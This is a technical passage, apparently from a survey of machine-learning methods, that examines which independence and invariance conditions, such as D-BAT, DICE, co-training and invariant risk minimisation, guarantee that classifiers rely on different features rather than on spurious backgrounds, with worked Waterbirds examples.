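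In the D-BAT experiments, averaging two models trained to disagree improved accuracy little more, if any, than averaging two ordinary models. On Office-Home with unlabelled test data, averaging raised accuracy from 51.1% to 52.7% for the D-BAT models and from 50.4% to 52.0% for the ordinary ones, a gain of 1.6 points in both cases. With unlabelled data in another visual style, the gains were 2.8 points for D-BAT and 2.2 for the ordinary ensemble.

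On datasets where one D-BAT model was clearly better, averaging it with the other lowered the score. The pair scored 87.5% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on Camelyon17, while the better model alone scored 88.7% and 93.1%. A weaker model with different errors can help in a vote among several models, but when only two are averaged, it can also turn the better model's correct prediction into a wrong one.

Pagliardini and colleagues also used D-BAT ensembles to detect unfamiliar images. They trained four models on five CIFAR-10 classes and made them disagree on the other five. On images from CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes, most of the ensemble's predicted probabilities were below 0.7, whereas an ordinary ensemble gave many above 0.9. Accuracy on familiar images was similar, at 91.2% and 92%. The lower confidence on unfamiliar images is useful, but models can produce it without relying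 on different features. The background predictor and its opposite would average to 50% on every target photograph, the strongest possible warning, even though neither uses the bird.

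## Independence conditions that guarantee different features

A condition guarantees different features only if predictors that share a feature can never meet it. Neither frequent disagreement nor a gain in ensemble accuracy meets this standard. Statistical independence looks more promising, but it has several versions. The weakest applies only to the models' outputs on target data, and the strongest restricts the information available to each model.

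### Independent outputs on target data

DivDis's penalty encourages two models' outputs to be independent on target data. The background predictor S and the hidden-bit predictor S XOR N meet this condition even though both use the background.

Having target labels would not fix this problem. In the four-bit example, C, S and N are independent coin flips on target data, so S and S XOR N are also independent among waterbirds and among landbirds. The independence condition also rejects the good pair S and C whenever the mix rate is not 0.5.

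### Independence given the label on source data

Two accurate models must agree on most source data because both match the label. To remove this agreement, it seems sensible to require their outputs to be independent among examples with the same label.

Any two models that are perfect on source data satisfy this condition. Both output 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, so each output is constant once we fix the label, and a constant is independent of everything. Two copies of the background predictor therefore satisfy it, as does any other pair from the 16,384 rules that fit the source labels in the four-bit example.

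The condition rules out some pairs of predictors when models make mistakes. In the ordinary Waterbirds data, the background gives the wrong label for 5% of each kind of bird. Two background predictors err on the same photographs, so given the label they share H(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits, while a background predictor and a perfect bird predictor share 0 bits. The hidden bit N doesn't change these values, because it is always 0 on source data, so S XOR N equals S. But two perfect bird predictors also share 0 bits, so a score of zero shows that two models don't share mistakes, not that they use different features.

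#### Conditional redundancy

Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, train ensembles with a version of this condition. They want the members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons". Their penalty applies to each network's representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer, and not to the answer itself. (They call these numbers features, but a representation can encode many properties of the input or none that a person would name.) If X is the image, Y its label and Z₁ and Z₂ the two representations, training minimises

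$$\tfrac1\beta\big[I(X;Z_1|Y)+I(X;Z_2|Y)\big]-\big[I(Y;Z_1)+I(Y;Z_2)\big]+\delta\, I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$$

The first bracket penalises information about the image that doesn't help identify its class. The second rewards information about the class. The last term, weighted by δ, is the conditional redundancy, the information that the two representations share beyond the class.

Conditional redundancy is hard to compute for long lists of numbers, so Rame and Cord estimate it with a second network, called a discriminator:

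1. They take both networks' representations of the same image.
2. They also take the first network's representation of one image and the second network's representation of a different image from the same class.
3. The discriminator learns to tell these two kinds of pair apart, given the class.
4. Meanwhile, the two networks learn to make the pairs indistinguishable.

Suppose both networks encode a boat in the background of one waterbird photograph. The representation of another waterbird probably won't include the boat, so the discriminator can use it. The penalty falls if one network stops encoding the boat.

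Unlike the boat, water appears in every waterbird photograph in Waterbirds-CC. Both representations encode water whether they come from one photograph or two, so the discriminator cannot tell the two cases apart. Two networks that each encode only "water" or "land" achieve the best possible value of every term in the objective, because their representations identify the class perfectly and contain nothing else about the photograph. The first bracket even pushes the networks towards this result by penalising details, such as the exact shade of blue, that could have revealed that both networks encode the water.

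The method helps in ordinary image classification, the task Rame and Cord designed it for, where networks do make errors. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of four networks with shared early layers reached 77.51% accuracy, compared with 76.78% without the extra terms. Five fully separate networks trained with DICE matched seven ordinary ones. Rame and Cord measured diversity as the ratio of errors that only one of two members makes to errors that both make. A high weight on redundancy created too much diversity, and δ = 0.2 best balanced diversity with the members' own accuracy. Penalising all shared information, instead of only the part beyond the label, produced the same diversity but less accurate members, because that penalty also removes information about the class.

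These results concern shared errors, and Rame and Cord didn't test which cues the members used. They found that the discriminator's output helps recognise images outside the training distribution. They had suspected that the two representations would be more strongly related on such images, and conclude that training removes shared information only where it occurs in the training data.

### Independence from a feature, given everything else

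A stronger condition compares a model's output with the feature itself, not with another model's output. Let S be the feature and let R stand for all the other factors that make up the input. Suppose that the output f(S, R) is a deterministic function of these factors, and that every combination of their values occurs with a probability above zero. Then the model ignores S exactly when

$$I(f;S\,|\,R)=0$$

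One direction of the proof is immediate. If the model ignores S, its output depends only on R. Fixing R therefore makes the output constant, and so independent of S.

For the other direction, suppose the output is independent of S given R. Take any value r of the other factors and any two values s and s′ of the feature, and let y be the output at (s, r). The model is deterministic, so y has probability 1 given s and r. Every combination of values occurs, so independence implies that y also has probability 1 given s′ and r. The output at (s′, r) is therefore also y, so changing S alone never changes the output.

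The quantity is also easy to calculate. Once we know S and R, a deterministic output has no uncertainty left, so

$$I(f;S\,|\,R)=H(f\,|\,R)-H(f\,|\,S,R)=H(f\,|\,R)$$

It is the uncertainty about the output that remains when we know everything except S. For the hidden-bit predictor, knowing C, D and N leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the result is 1 bit. If we don't fix N, the output and S share 0 bits of information. The table shows the results of the same calculation on the target data of the four-bit example.

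| Rule | Bits shared with C, all else fixed | Bits shared with S, all else fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 |
| S XOR D | 0 | 1 |
| S XOR N | 0 | 1 |
| C XOR N | 1 | 0 |
| C AND S | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C OR S | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each rule gets a nonzero value for each feature it uses and zero for any it doesn't use. AND gets half a bit for the background because the background determines its output when the bird is a waterbird and has no effect when the bird is a landbird.

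Computer scientists have long used the same notion of dependence to study security. In lecture notes on information flow, Chong and Guo (2024) attribute it to Cohen (1976), who wrote that a program's output "strongly depends" on an input if changing only that input can change the output. A secret is protected in this sense if the program's public outputs don't strongly depend on it. The standard is strict, since even an encrypted message strongly depends on the original, just as S XOR N depends on S.

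#### When a combination is missing

The guarantee fails if some combinations of C and S never occur. In the Waterbirds-CC source data, each type of bird appears with only one background, so every rule's output is independent of S given C, even if the rule outputs S itself.

A single missing combination can be enough to cause an error. Suppose the target photographs include waterbirds on land but no landbirds on water.

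| Shape C | Background S | In the data? | Output of C | Output of C OR S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The two rules give the same output for every input in the data, and both outputs are independent of the background given the bird. But the OR rule would classify a landbird on water as a waterbird. When the data is incomplete, independence shows only that the output is the same for any two inputs that differ only in S and both occur in the data.

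The domain flag can hide a gap of this kind even when the target data contain every combination of bird and background. A rule that predicts from the bird when D is 1 and from the background when D is 0 fits the source labels and ignores the background on all target data. It would still use the background on old-camera photographs, but neither dataset includes an old-camera photograph of a waterbird on land.

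#### When a factor is missing from the list

Suppose a researcher lists the bird and the background as the factors but doesn't know about the speck on the lens, N. Given the bird, the hidden-bit predictor's output, S XOR N, is independent of the background, so the predictor appears not to use the background. The result doesn't apply here because the output is not a function of the listed factors. The researcher could notice this because the output differs between photographs with the same bird and background. In a deterministic model, any such variation shows that the list is incomplete.

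An omission can also lead to the opposite error. Suppose that photographs with water also show the bird's reflection, and that a model uses only the reflection. If the list leaves out the reflection, the model's output will depend on the background given the listed factors, even though replacing the water and keeping the reflection wouldn't change the output. Adding the reflection to the list doesn't solve the problem if no photograph shows a reflection without water, because the data then lack some combinations of water and reflection.

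A longer list of factors reduces the risk of omissions but requires more data. Twenty yes-or-no factors have 1,048,576 combinations. A collection of ordinary photographs is unlikely to contain two that differ only in their backgrounds, so a researcher who wants to apply the result usually has to create the missing photographs by editing.

### Giving each model its own part of the input

We can rule out a model's use of a feature by restricting its input, without checking the trained model afterwards. Suppose one model receives only a part x₁ of each bird image and another receives only a different part x₂. If changing the background, with everything else fixed, never changes x₁, no model that receives only x₁ can use the background, because the same x₁ always produces the same output. This holds for any architecture or training method. Likewise, the second model cannot use the bird if changing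 the bird never changes x₂.

Each part must therefore carry no information about the other model's feature, even when we fix the other factors. Independence alone is again too weak. For example, if x₁ were the single bit S XOR N, it would carry no information about the background on its own, but changing the background would change x₁.

Real photographs rarely divide this neatly. A researcher might split each Waterbirds photograph into two parts, a rectangle around the bird and the scenery outside it. The rectangle would probably include some water around the bird's feet, so both parts would reveal the background. Under complete correlation, both models could then rely on the background and still classify the source data perfectly, and simplicity bias makes this likely. Cutting along the bird's outline would keep the water out of the first part, but it would leave a bird-shaped hole in the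 second, which a network could use to recognise the bird.

#### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, also use separate inputs, but to learn from very few labels. They train two classifiers to recognise the home pages of university courses. One uses the words on a page, and the other uses the words in links to it. Blum and Mitchell call these two parts of the data "views".

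Both classifiers first train on 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages. In each round, each classifier examines a pool of 75 unlabelled pages and chooses the one it most confidently labels as a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else. These pages, with their new labels, join the training set for both classifiers. After 30 rounds, the error rates, averaged over five random splits of 1,051 pages, were as follows.

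| Training | Words on the page | Words in links | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. The link classifier improved least, perhaps because links contain few words.

Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that each view alone determines the label, and that the views are independent given the label. Suppose the page classifier is right about 60% of course pages and 60% of other pages. Its mistakes don't depend on the words in the links, so if its predictions are used as labels to train the link classifier, the errors in those labels are random. A classifier can learn the right rule from labels with random errors if it has enough examples, and unlabelled pages are easy to collect. Blum and Mitchell prove that any initial classifier somewhat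 better than guessing is enough, as long as the second view's rule is of a type that can be learned from randomly corrupted labels.

Shared features would undermine this argument. If both parts of a photograph reveal the background, a model that predicts from the background mislabels exactly the birds in the "wrong" scenery. Those mistakes are not random given the second model's input, so the second model can learn to repeat them.

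Co-training relies on agreement between models, unlike D-BAT, which relies on disagreement. Under the independence assumption, any text found on course pages can occur with any link text that points to course pages, and the same is true of other pages. A page-text model and a link-text model that always agree must therefore give one answer for all course pages and one for all other pages. Only four pairs of models can do this: the correct pair, its exact reverse, the pair that always answers "yes", and the pair that always answers "no". Blum and Mitchell list these pairs in a footnote and concede that their theorem can be read as a reason to doubt the independence assumption.

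The theory also requires a mix rate of 0, since the correct rules for the two views must never conflict. The Waterbirds-CC target data violate this assumption by design, because the bird and the background often indicate different labels. Training a bird model and a background model to agree on these data would degrade at least one of them.

#### Bounding error by disagreement

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turn agreement between views into a bound on error. If the views are independent given the label, two models can agree more often than chance only because both outputs carry information about the label. Take all the examples to which the second model gives a particular label, and let d be the share of them on which the first model gives another label. If d is below one half for every label, then the first model's error rate within each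 class is at most

$$\frac{d}{1-2d}$$

This simplified form leaves out sampling error, which shrinks with more unlabelled data and is larger for complex rules. It also leaves out cases where a model gives no answer, which the full theorem covers. If the models disagree on 5% of examples, the upper bound on the error is about 5.6%. The bound rises to 12.5% at 10% disagreement and about 33% at 20%.

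The bound depends on the independence assumption. Two background predictors never disagree, so d is 0 and the formula would give an error of 0%, but their true error is 50% on target data with a mix rate of 0.5. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the assumption is at best approximately true in practice and suggest extending the bound to allow a small amount of mutual information between the views given the label.

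Even when the assumption holds, unlabelled data can't show which answer belongs to which class. If two models both reverse their answers, they agree just as often as before, so the theorem bounds the error only up to a relabelling of the classes. A few labelled examples are enough to identify the correct labelling.

#### Estimating error from three views

With three views instead of two, it is possible to estimate each model's error and not just bound it. A simple case shows why. Suppose half the examples belong to each of two classes, and model i is right with probability aᵢ in both classes. The models' mistakes are independent given the label. Write bᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If Aᵢⱼ is the share of examples on which models i and j agree, then

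$$2A_{ij}-1=b_i b_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_1^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

For example, suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If model 1 is better than guessing, b₁ is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation, which needs no labels, gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for models 2 and 3.

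Two models would not be enough to determine the accuracies, because agreement on 74% of examples fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as it fits 98% and 75%. Even with three models, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, because reversing every model's answers leaves the agreement rates unchanged.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) generalises this idea to many classes of unequal size and to losses that depend on a model's probabilities. The version for plain right-or-wrong answers goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). The method combines averages over pairs and triples of views to solve for how strongly each view points to each class, given the true class. The number of examples needed grows with the number of classes, but not with the number of pixels or parameters.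 The target data can be very different from the source data, as long as the three views of the target data are independent given the label.

To test the method, Steinhardt and Liang built images that satisfy the assumption exactly. They made each one from three MNIST images of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and estimated its loss on 10,000 unlabelled ones, in which they dimmed each pixel according to its distance from the centre. The estimates stayed accurate as they increased the dimming. The method can also improve a model by retraining it on unlabelled data. With slight dimming, the retrained model did worse than the original, but with strong dimming its performance stayed close to that of a model trained on labelled dimmed images.

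All three views in this experiment show the shape of a digit. They are strictly separate features, since changing the pixels from one image doesn't change the others, but they are the same kind of cue, and the dimming affected all of them. So independence given the label is enough to estimate error, but it doesn't mean that models will respond differently to a distribution shift.

Steinhardt and Liang consider the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their approach. Different styles of writing a 4, for instance, could make the views depend on each other even when the label is fixed. They address this by also conditioning on the style, which is the same kind of step as fixing N for the hidden-bit predictor. They leave open how much can be learned from views that remain partly dependent.

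The method also fails if a view is unrelated to the label. On target data with a mix rate of 0.5, the background is unrelated to the kind of bird, so a background model and any model that sees only the bird agree on half the photographs. The background model's b is 0, and the formula for the first model becomes zero divided by zero if the background model is second or third. Separate inputs can therefore guarantee that two models use different features on data where these methods can't estimate either model's accuracy.

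### The requirement on a pair

If f is supposed to use the bird and g the background, four conditions must hold. In these conditions, "rest" means every factor except the one being compared with the output. Every combination of factors must occur.

| Model | Sensitive to its own feature | Insensitive to the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| f | I(f; C given the rest) > 0 | I(f; S given the rest) = 0 |
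| g | I(g; S given the rest) > 0 | I(g; C given the rest) = 0 |

The two insensitivity conditions are not enough alone, since a model that gives every photograph the same answer meets both. Requiring source accuracy excludes that model. In the four-bit example, a model that fits the source labels and ignores the background must use the bird. Its output is 0 when C and S are both 0 and 1 when both are 1, so if changing S makes no difference, the change in output must come from C. With real photographs, the model might instead use a third cue, such as the lighting, so sensitivity to the bird needs its own test.

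Among the earlier pairs, S and C meet all four conditions. The pair S and S XOR N fails because neither model is sensitive to the bird, and the pair AND and OR fails because both models are sensitive to everything. C XOR N and S meet the conditions even though C XOR N is right about only half the target photographs, because the conditions concern which features the models use, not whether they use them correctly. C XOR N would fail the stricter goal that Daniels and colleagues set for ACE, which requires each head to reproduce a different human concept on the target data.

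Checking only one model of a pair leaves half of these conditions untested. For example, of the two DivDis heads trained on Waterbirds, one was a good bird classifier, but the other seemed to use both the bird and the background, so it probably failed the condition that it be insensitive to the bird.

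## Invariance conditions and when they can be learned from data

A model that ignores the background gives the same answer wherever the bird appears. Checking this directly requires photographs of every kind of bird against every kind of background, which ordinary datasets rarely include. Several lines of research therefore examine which consequences of ignoring a feature can be detected in ordinary data.

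### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, compare each input with versions of itself that nobody observed. Let Z be a property that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the background. X(z) is the input that would have arisen if Z had had the value z, with everything that Z doesn't cause left unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

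$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all values } z, z'$$

except perhaps on inputs that have probability 0.

Counterfactual invariance to a feature differs slightly from not using it, because X(z) also includes whatever Z causes. For example, replacing water with land also removes the bird's reflection, so a model that responds only to the reflection is not counterfactually invariant to the water, although it doesn't use the water in the strict sense.

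In the four-bit example, suppose a model fits the source labels and is invariant to the background S on source and target photographs. Its answers on target data can then depend only on the bird C and the unrelated detail N, because the domain flag D is always 1 there. This leaves 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 possible patterns of target answers. One of them follows C, but others follow C XOR D or C XOR N, or give "waterbird" for every target photograph. Invariance to the background therefore rules out most patterns but doesn't guarantee that the model classifies the bird correctly on target data.

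### Signs that invariance leaves in data

Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that every counterfactually invariant model must satisfy. Checking them requires the value of Z for each example but no edited inputs. Which condition applies depends on whether the label influences the input or the reverse.

Film reviews are an example of the first case. The reviewer's star rating and the film's genre, Z, both influence the words of the review. An invariant model can use only the part of the text that genre doesn't influence. Among reviews with the same rating, that part is independent of genre, so the model's output must be too.

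Waterbirds also fits this case, since the label determined which bird was pasted onto the background. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, the background matches the label in 80% of photographs, and a model that ignores the background classifies 90% of each kind of bird correctly. On either background, it answers "waterbird" for 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds. But it gives this answer for 74% of all photographs with water and 26% of those with land, because most birds on water are waterbirds. Requiring predictions to be independent of the background without fixing the label would wrongly reject this model.

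In the second case, the input influences the label. Suppose the label is the number of readers who mark a product review as helpful, and Z is whether the review is positive. Book reviews might be more positive than others and also attract more helpful votes. An invariant model might use whether the review compares the product with rivals, if sentiment doesn't influence that. Its output is then independent of sentiment across all reviews.

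Fixing the number of votes would break this independence. Among reviews with many votes, one without a comparison is more likely to be about a book, since that would explain its votes. It is therefore also more likely to be positive.

| Direction of influence | Source of the association between label and Z | Sign of an invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| Label influences input | common cause or selection | output independent of Z, given the label |
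| Input influences label | common cause | output independent of Z |
| Input influences label | selection of examples | output independent of Z, given the label |

Selection means that an example's label and Z affect whether the example enters the dataset. The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once we know Z and the part of the input that Z doesn't influence, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

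People can disagree about the causal direction between a photograph and its label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which one student recalls the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of the writer's intention, so the label influences the pixels. The other student replies that people usually label pictures by looking at them, so the pixels influence the label.

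Choosing the wrong causal direction can make a model less accurate and less invariant. Veitch and colleagues trained language models with a penalty for violating one of the two invariance conditions. In one test, they changed common words such as "the" to a marked spelling whenever a random bit was 1, and arranged the data so that this bit predicted a review's score. Because the score influences the text here, the correct condition is the one that holds the label fixed. With that penalty, reversing the bit changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the other penalty, it changed 2.8% at best, and accuracy fell more. On natural reviews where the product category influenced the text, the wrong penalty made models more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

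#### Why the signs are not enough

The hidden-bit predictor S XOR N shows both signs on target data but isn't invariant to the background. Veitch and colleagues explain that the signs concern distributions of outputs, whereas counterfactual invariance must hold for each input.

Source data can also lack some combinations of label and background. In the Waterbirds-CC source data, each label always appears with the same background, so every model's predictions are automatically independent of the background once the label is fixed. Requiring independence without fixing the label would reject every accurate model, including one that uses only the bird, because predicting the label also predicts the background.

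Veitch and colleagues regard the gap between counterfactual invariance and the independence conditions it implies as a basic limit of observational data. In their experiments, penalising violations of the right condition made models less sensitive to edited text, but the theory does not guarantee this.

### Invariant models can share a feature

A model that gives the same answer for every input is invariant to any change in the input, and training can produce such a model. When Veitch and colleagues applied too strong an invariance penalty on a sentence-comparison task, the model gave every input the same label, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to 0%.

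Requiring source accuracy rules out a constant answer but not shared features. For example, C and C XOR N both use the bird and are invariant to the background, yet they disagree on half the target photographs. Making two models invariant to the background can only push both towards the remaining cues. For the two models to use different features, the second must be invariant to the bird and sensitive to the background, as in the conditions on a pair.

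### Invariant causal prediction

The signs above require someone to name the unwanted feature and record it. Another approach tries to find stable features by comparing environments, which are datasets gathered under different conditions, such as in different countries. A feature whose relation to the label changes between environments is probably a shortcut.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that some set A of the input variables determines the label Y in the same way in every environment e:

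$$Y^e = g(X_A^e, \varepsilon^e)$$

The function g doesn't change between environments, and the noise ε is independent of the variables in A and always has the same distribution. Equivalently, the distribution of the label given those variables is the same everywhere. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the label's direct causes form such a set, provided that no environment intervenes on the label itself. The procedure has three steps:

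1. For every subset of the input variables, test whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep every subset that the test doesn't reject.
3. Return only the variables that belong to all the remaining subsets.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every returned variable belongs to A. This is because A is not rejected with at least that probability, and when it isn't, step 3 can't return any variable outside A. The procedure can still miss variables in A or return none at all.

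In one example, Peters and colleagues use experiments in which researchers disabled genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations, even though nobody had disabled that gene. The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

#### Two countries with different backgrounds

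A variant of the bird task shows how the procedure works. Suppose half the labels in each of two countries are "waterbird". The bird's shape matches the label in 75% of photographs in both countries, perhaps because some labels are wrong. The background matches the label in 90% of photographs in the first country and 80% in the second. Given the label, mismatches in shape and background are independent. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyse a two-bit task with the same numbers in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The table gives the share of "waterbird" labels among photographs with each description.

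| What we know about the photograph | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Waterbird shape | 75% | 75% |
| Water background | 90% | 80% |
| Waterbird shape on water | 96% | 92% |
| Waterbird shape on land | 25% | 43% |

The shape has a stable relation to the label, and the background doesn't. But the share of waterbirds is 50% in both countries, so the empty set also passes the tests. The shape is therefore not in every remaining subset, and the procedure returns no features.

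Another difference between the countries would solve this. Suppose 80% of the second country's photographs show a waterbird shape, while each shape still matches its label 75% of the time. The share of "waterbird" labels there becomes 65%, which rules out the empty set. With enough data, the procedure then rejects every subset except the shape.

With only one environment, Peters and colleagues' procedure cannot identify any causes, because the empty set of variables always passes its invariance test. The procedure also needs predefined variables, but a photograph consists of pixels.

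### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues try to learn the stable variables from raw inputs. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts information from the input, and a classifier w, which turns that information into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w \text{ minimising } R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over } \bar w, \text{ in every } e$$

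The constraint requires the same classifier, applied to the representation, to be optimal in every training environment. For standard losses, this holds exactly when the average label for each value of the representation is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

In the two-country example, a representation that keeps only the shape satisfies the constraint, because the best prediction for a waterbird shape is 75% in both countries. A representation that keeps the background doesn't, because the best prediction for a water background is 90% in one country and 80% in the other. An empty representation also satisfies the constraint but has a higher loss, so IRM selects the shape-only representation.

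A model trained in the ordinary way on the combined photographs would follow the background when shape and background conflict, because a waterbird shape on land is labeled "waterbird" only 35% of the time. If the background matches the label in 10% of photographs from a third country, the ordinary model is right on 10% of them, while the shape model is still right on 75%.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues also give a practical version, IRMv1:

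$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the loss in any environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on coloured digits with the same mismatch rates as in the three countries. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% when the colour relation reversed. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the reversed one. A network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0% in the reversed environment, and no model that ignores colour could exceed 75%.

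So IRMv1 can find a stable feature from only two environments, but these figures probably overstate how well it would do without labelled test data. Kamath and colleagues point out that in the original experiment, the IRMv1 settings were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were chosen arbitrarily.

### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across enough different environments extends to all the environments their theory covers. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, the proof requires more than d − r + d/r environments. For d = 100 and r = 10, that means more than 100 environments.

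Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find a sharper limit for classification. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and dₑ others have a relation that varies between environments. Given the label, all the features are normally distributed, and the input is a linear function of them. Apart from exceptional cases, IRM's best solution ignores the varying features only if there are more than dₑ environments, even with unlimited data from each.

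A small example shows why. Suppose the background has two varying features, blueness and brightness, both with variance 1 within each class.

| Environment | Average blueness | Average brightness | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 for waterbirds, −2 for landbirds | +1, −1 | +3, −3 |
| Second | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | +3, −3 |
| Third | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | +4, −4 |

In the first two environments, the sum of blueness and brightness has the same relation to the label, although neither feature does on its own. A representation can therefore include this sum and still satisfy IRM's constraint. Adding the sum to the bird features lowers the training loss, so the model that minimizes IRM's objective uses the background. In the third environment, the sum has a different relation to the label, and no other weighted sum of the two features has the same average in all three.

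Each new environment removes one way to combine the varying features, so with 100 such features, IRM would need at least 101 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more varying features than environments. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only varying features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

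#### Nonlinear models

More environments help less when the representation can be any function. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that extracts only the stable features when the varying features resemble those in training, and all the features otherwise. The resulting predictor has an IRMv1 penalty close to zero because it matches the best invariant predictor on all but a tiny share of the training data.

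That share falls exponentially with the number of varying features. For one setting of the construction (ε = 1.5) and 1,000 varying features, the bound on it is below one in ten trillion. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, the same predictor almost always gives the same answers as one trained the ordinary way. If the varying features' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

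This construction resembles a model that relies on the bird in photographs from old cameras and on the background in photographs from new ones. Invariance across the old cameras can't rule out such a model. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Still, guaranteeing good behaviour in this setting requires training environments that roughly cover the possible test environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do about as well as training for invariance in that case.

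#### A weakness in the practical penalty

Even in the two-bit task, IRMv1 can favor a model that uses the background over one that doesn't. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the shape matches the label in 90% of photographs in every environment, while the background matches it in 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other. They code the labels as +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label.

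Because the task is symmetric, we can describe a model by two scores for the class that the shape indicates. Let a be its score when the background agrees with the shape and b its score when it doesn't. If the background mismatches the label on a share β of photographs, the penalty is zero when

$$0.9a^2+0.1b^2-0.9a+0.1b+\beta\,(a-b)\big(1-0.8(a+b)\big)=0$$

A model satisfies this for every β if the first four terms add to zero and the last term is zero. The last term is zero when a = b or a + b = 1.25. The first case gives the intended model, which has a score of 0.8 on both backgrounds. The second case includes a model with scores of about 0.96 and 0.29. This model uses the background, yet its penalty is zero however many environments of this type we add.

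| Model | Score, background agrees | Score, background conflicts | Loss, background matches 80% | Loss, background matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Intended invariant model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Model chosen with the scaling condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

All three models label every photograph by the bird's shape. The background affects only their confidence, so a test that recorded only labels would not detect the background's effect.

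When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these correlations, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ordinary training in the reversed environment. The two performed about equally there, although the exact calculation suggests that IRMv1 would be clearly worse.

The full IRM constraint avoids this failure because it allows any classifier on top of the representation, not just a change of scale. For the two-bit task, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments of this kind are enough to find all the invariant predictors under the full constraint.

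Several invariant predictors can exist. In another example, two inputs each have a stable relation to the label, and every predictor that satisfies the constraint depends on at most one of them. IRM returns the one with the lower training loss, which can have the higher loss in a new environment. The example contains two useful invariant predictors that use different features, but IRM has no term that would make it return both.

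Small samples add another difficulty, because measured correlations never match the true ones exactly. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the mismatch rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. Only the model that always outputs 0 then satisfied the exact scaling condition. A finite penalty weight allows small violations of the condition, but nobody had a principled way to choose the weight.

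### One source dataset with complete correlation

Waterbirds-CC provides labels from only one environment, so IRM's constraint has no effect: the best classifier for any representation is already the best in every available environment. IRM becomes ordinary training, and simplicity bias again determines whether the classifier relies on the bird or the background.

Collecting source photographs in more countries wouldn't help if the correlation remained complete. If every waterbird in every country is on water, the background predicts the label perfectly everywhere, so its relation to the label is as stable as the bird's. In the four-bit example, all 16,384 rules that fit the source labels satisfy the IRM constraint with zero loss. IRM needs environments in which the correlation varies in strength, so at least one must include examples where the background conflicts with the bird.

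Splitting the source photographs into artificial environments can't supply those examples either. Peters and colleagues show that a valid split can be based on a variable that the label doesn't influence, such as one recorded earlier. But even with a valid split, every group would still contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

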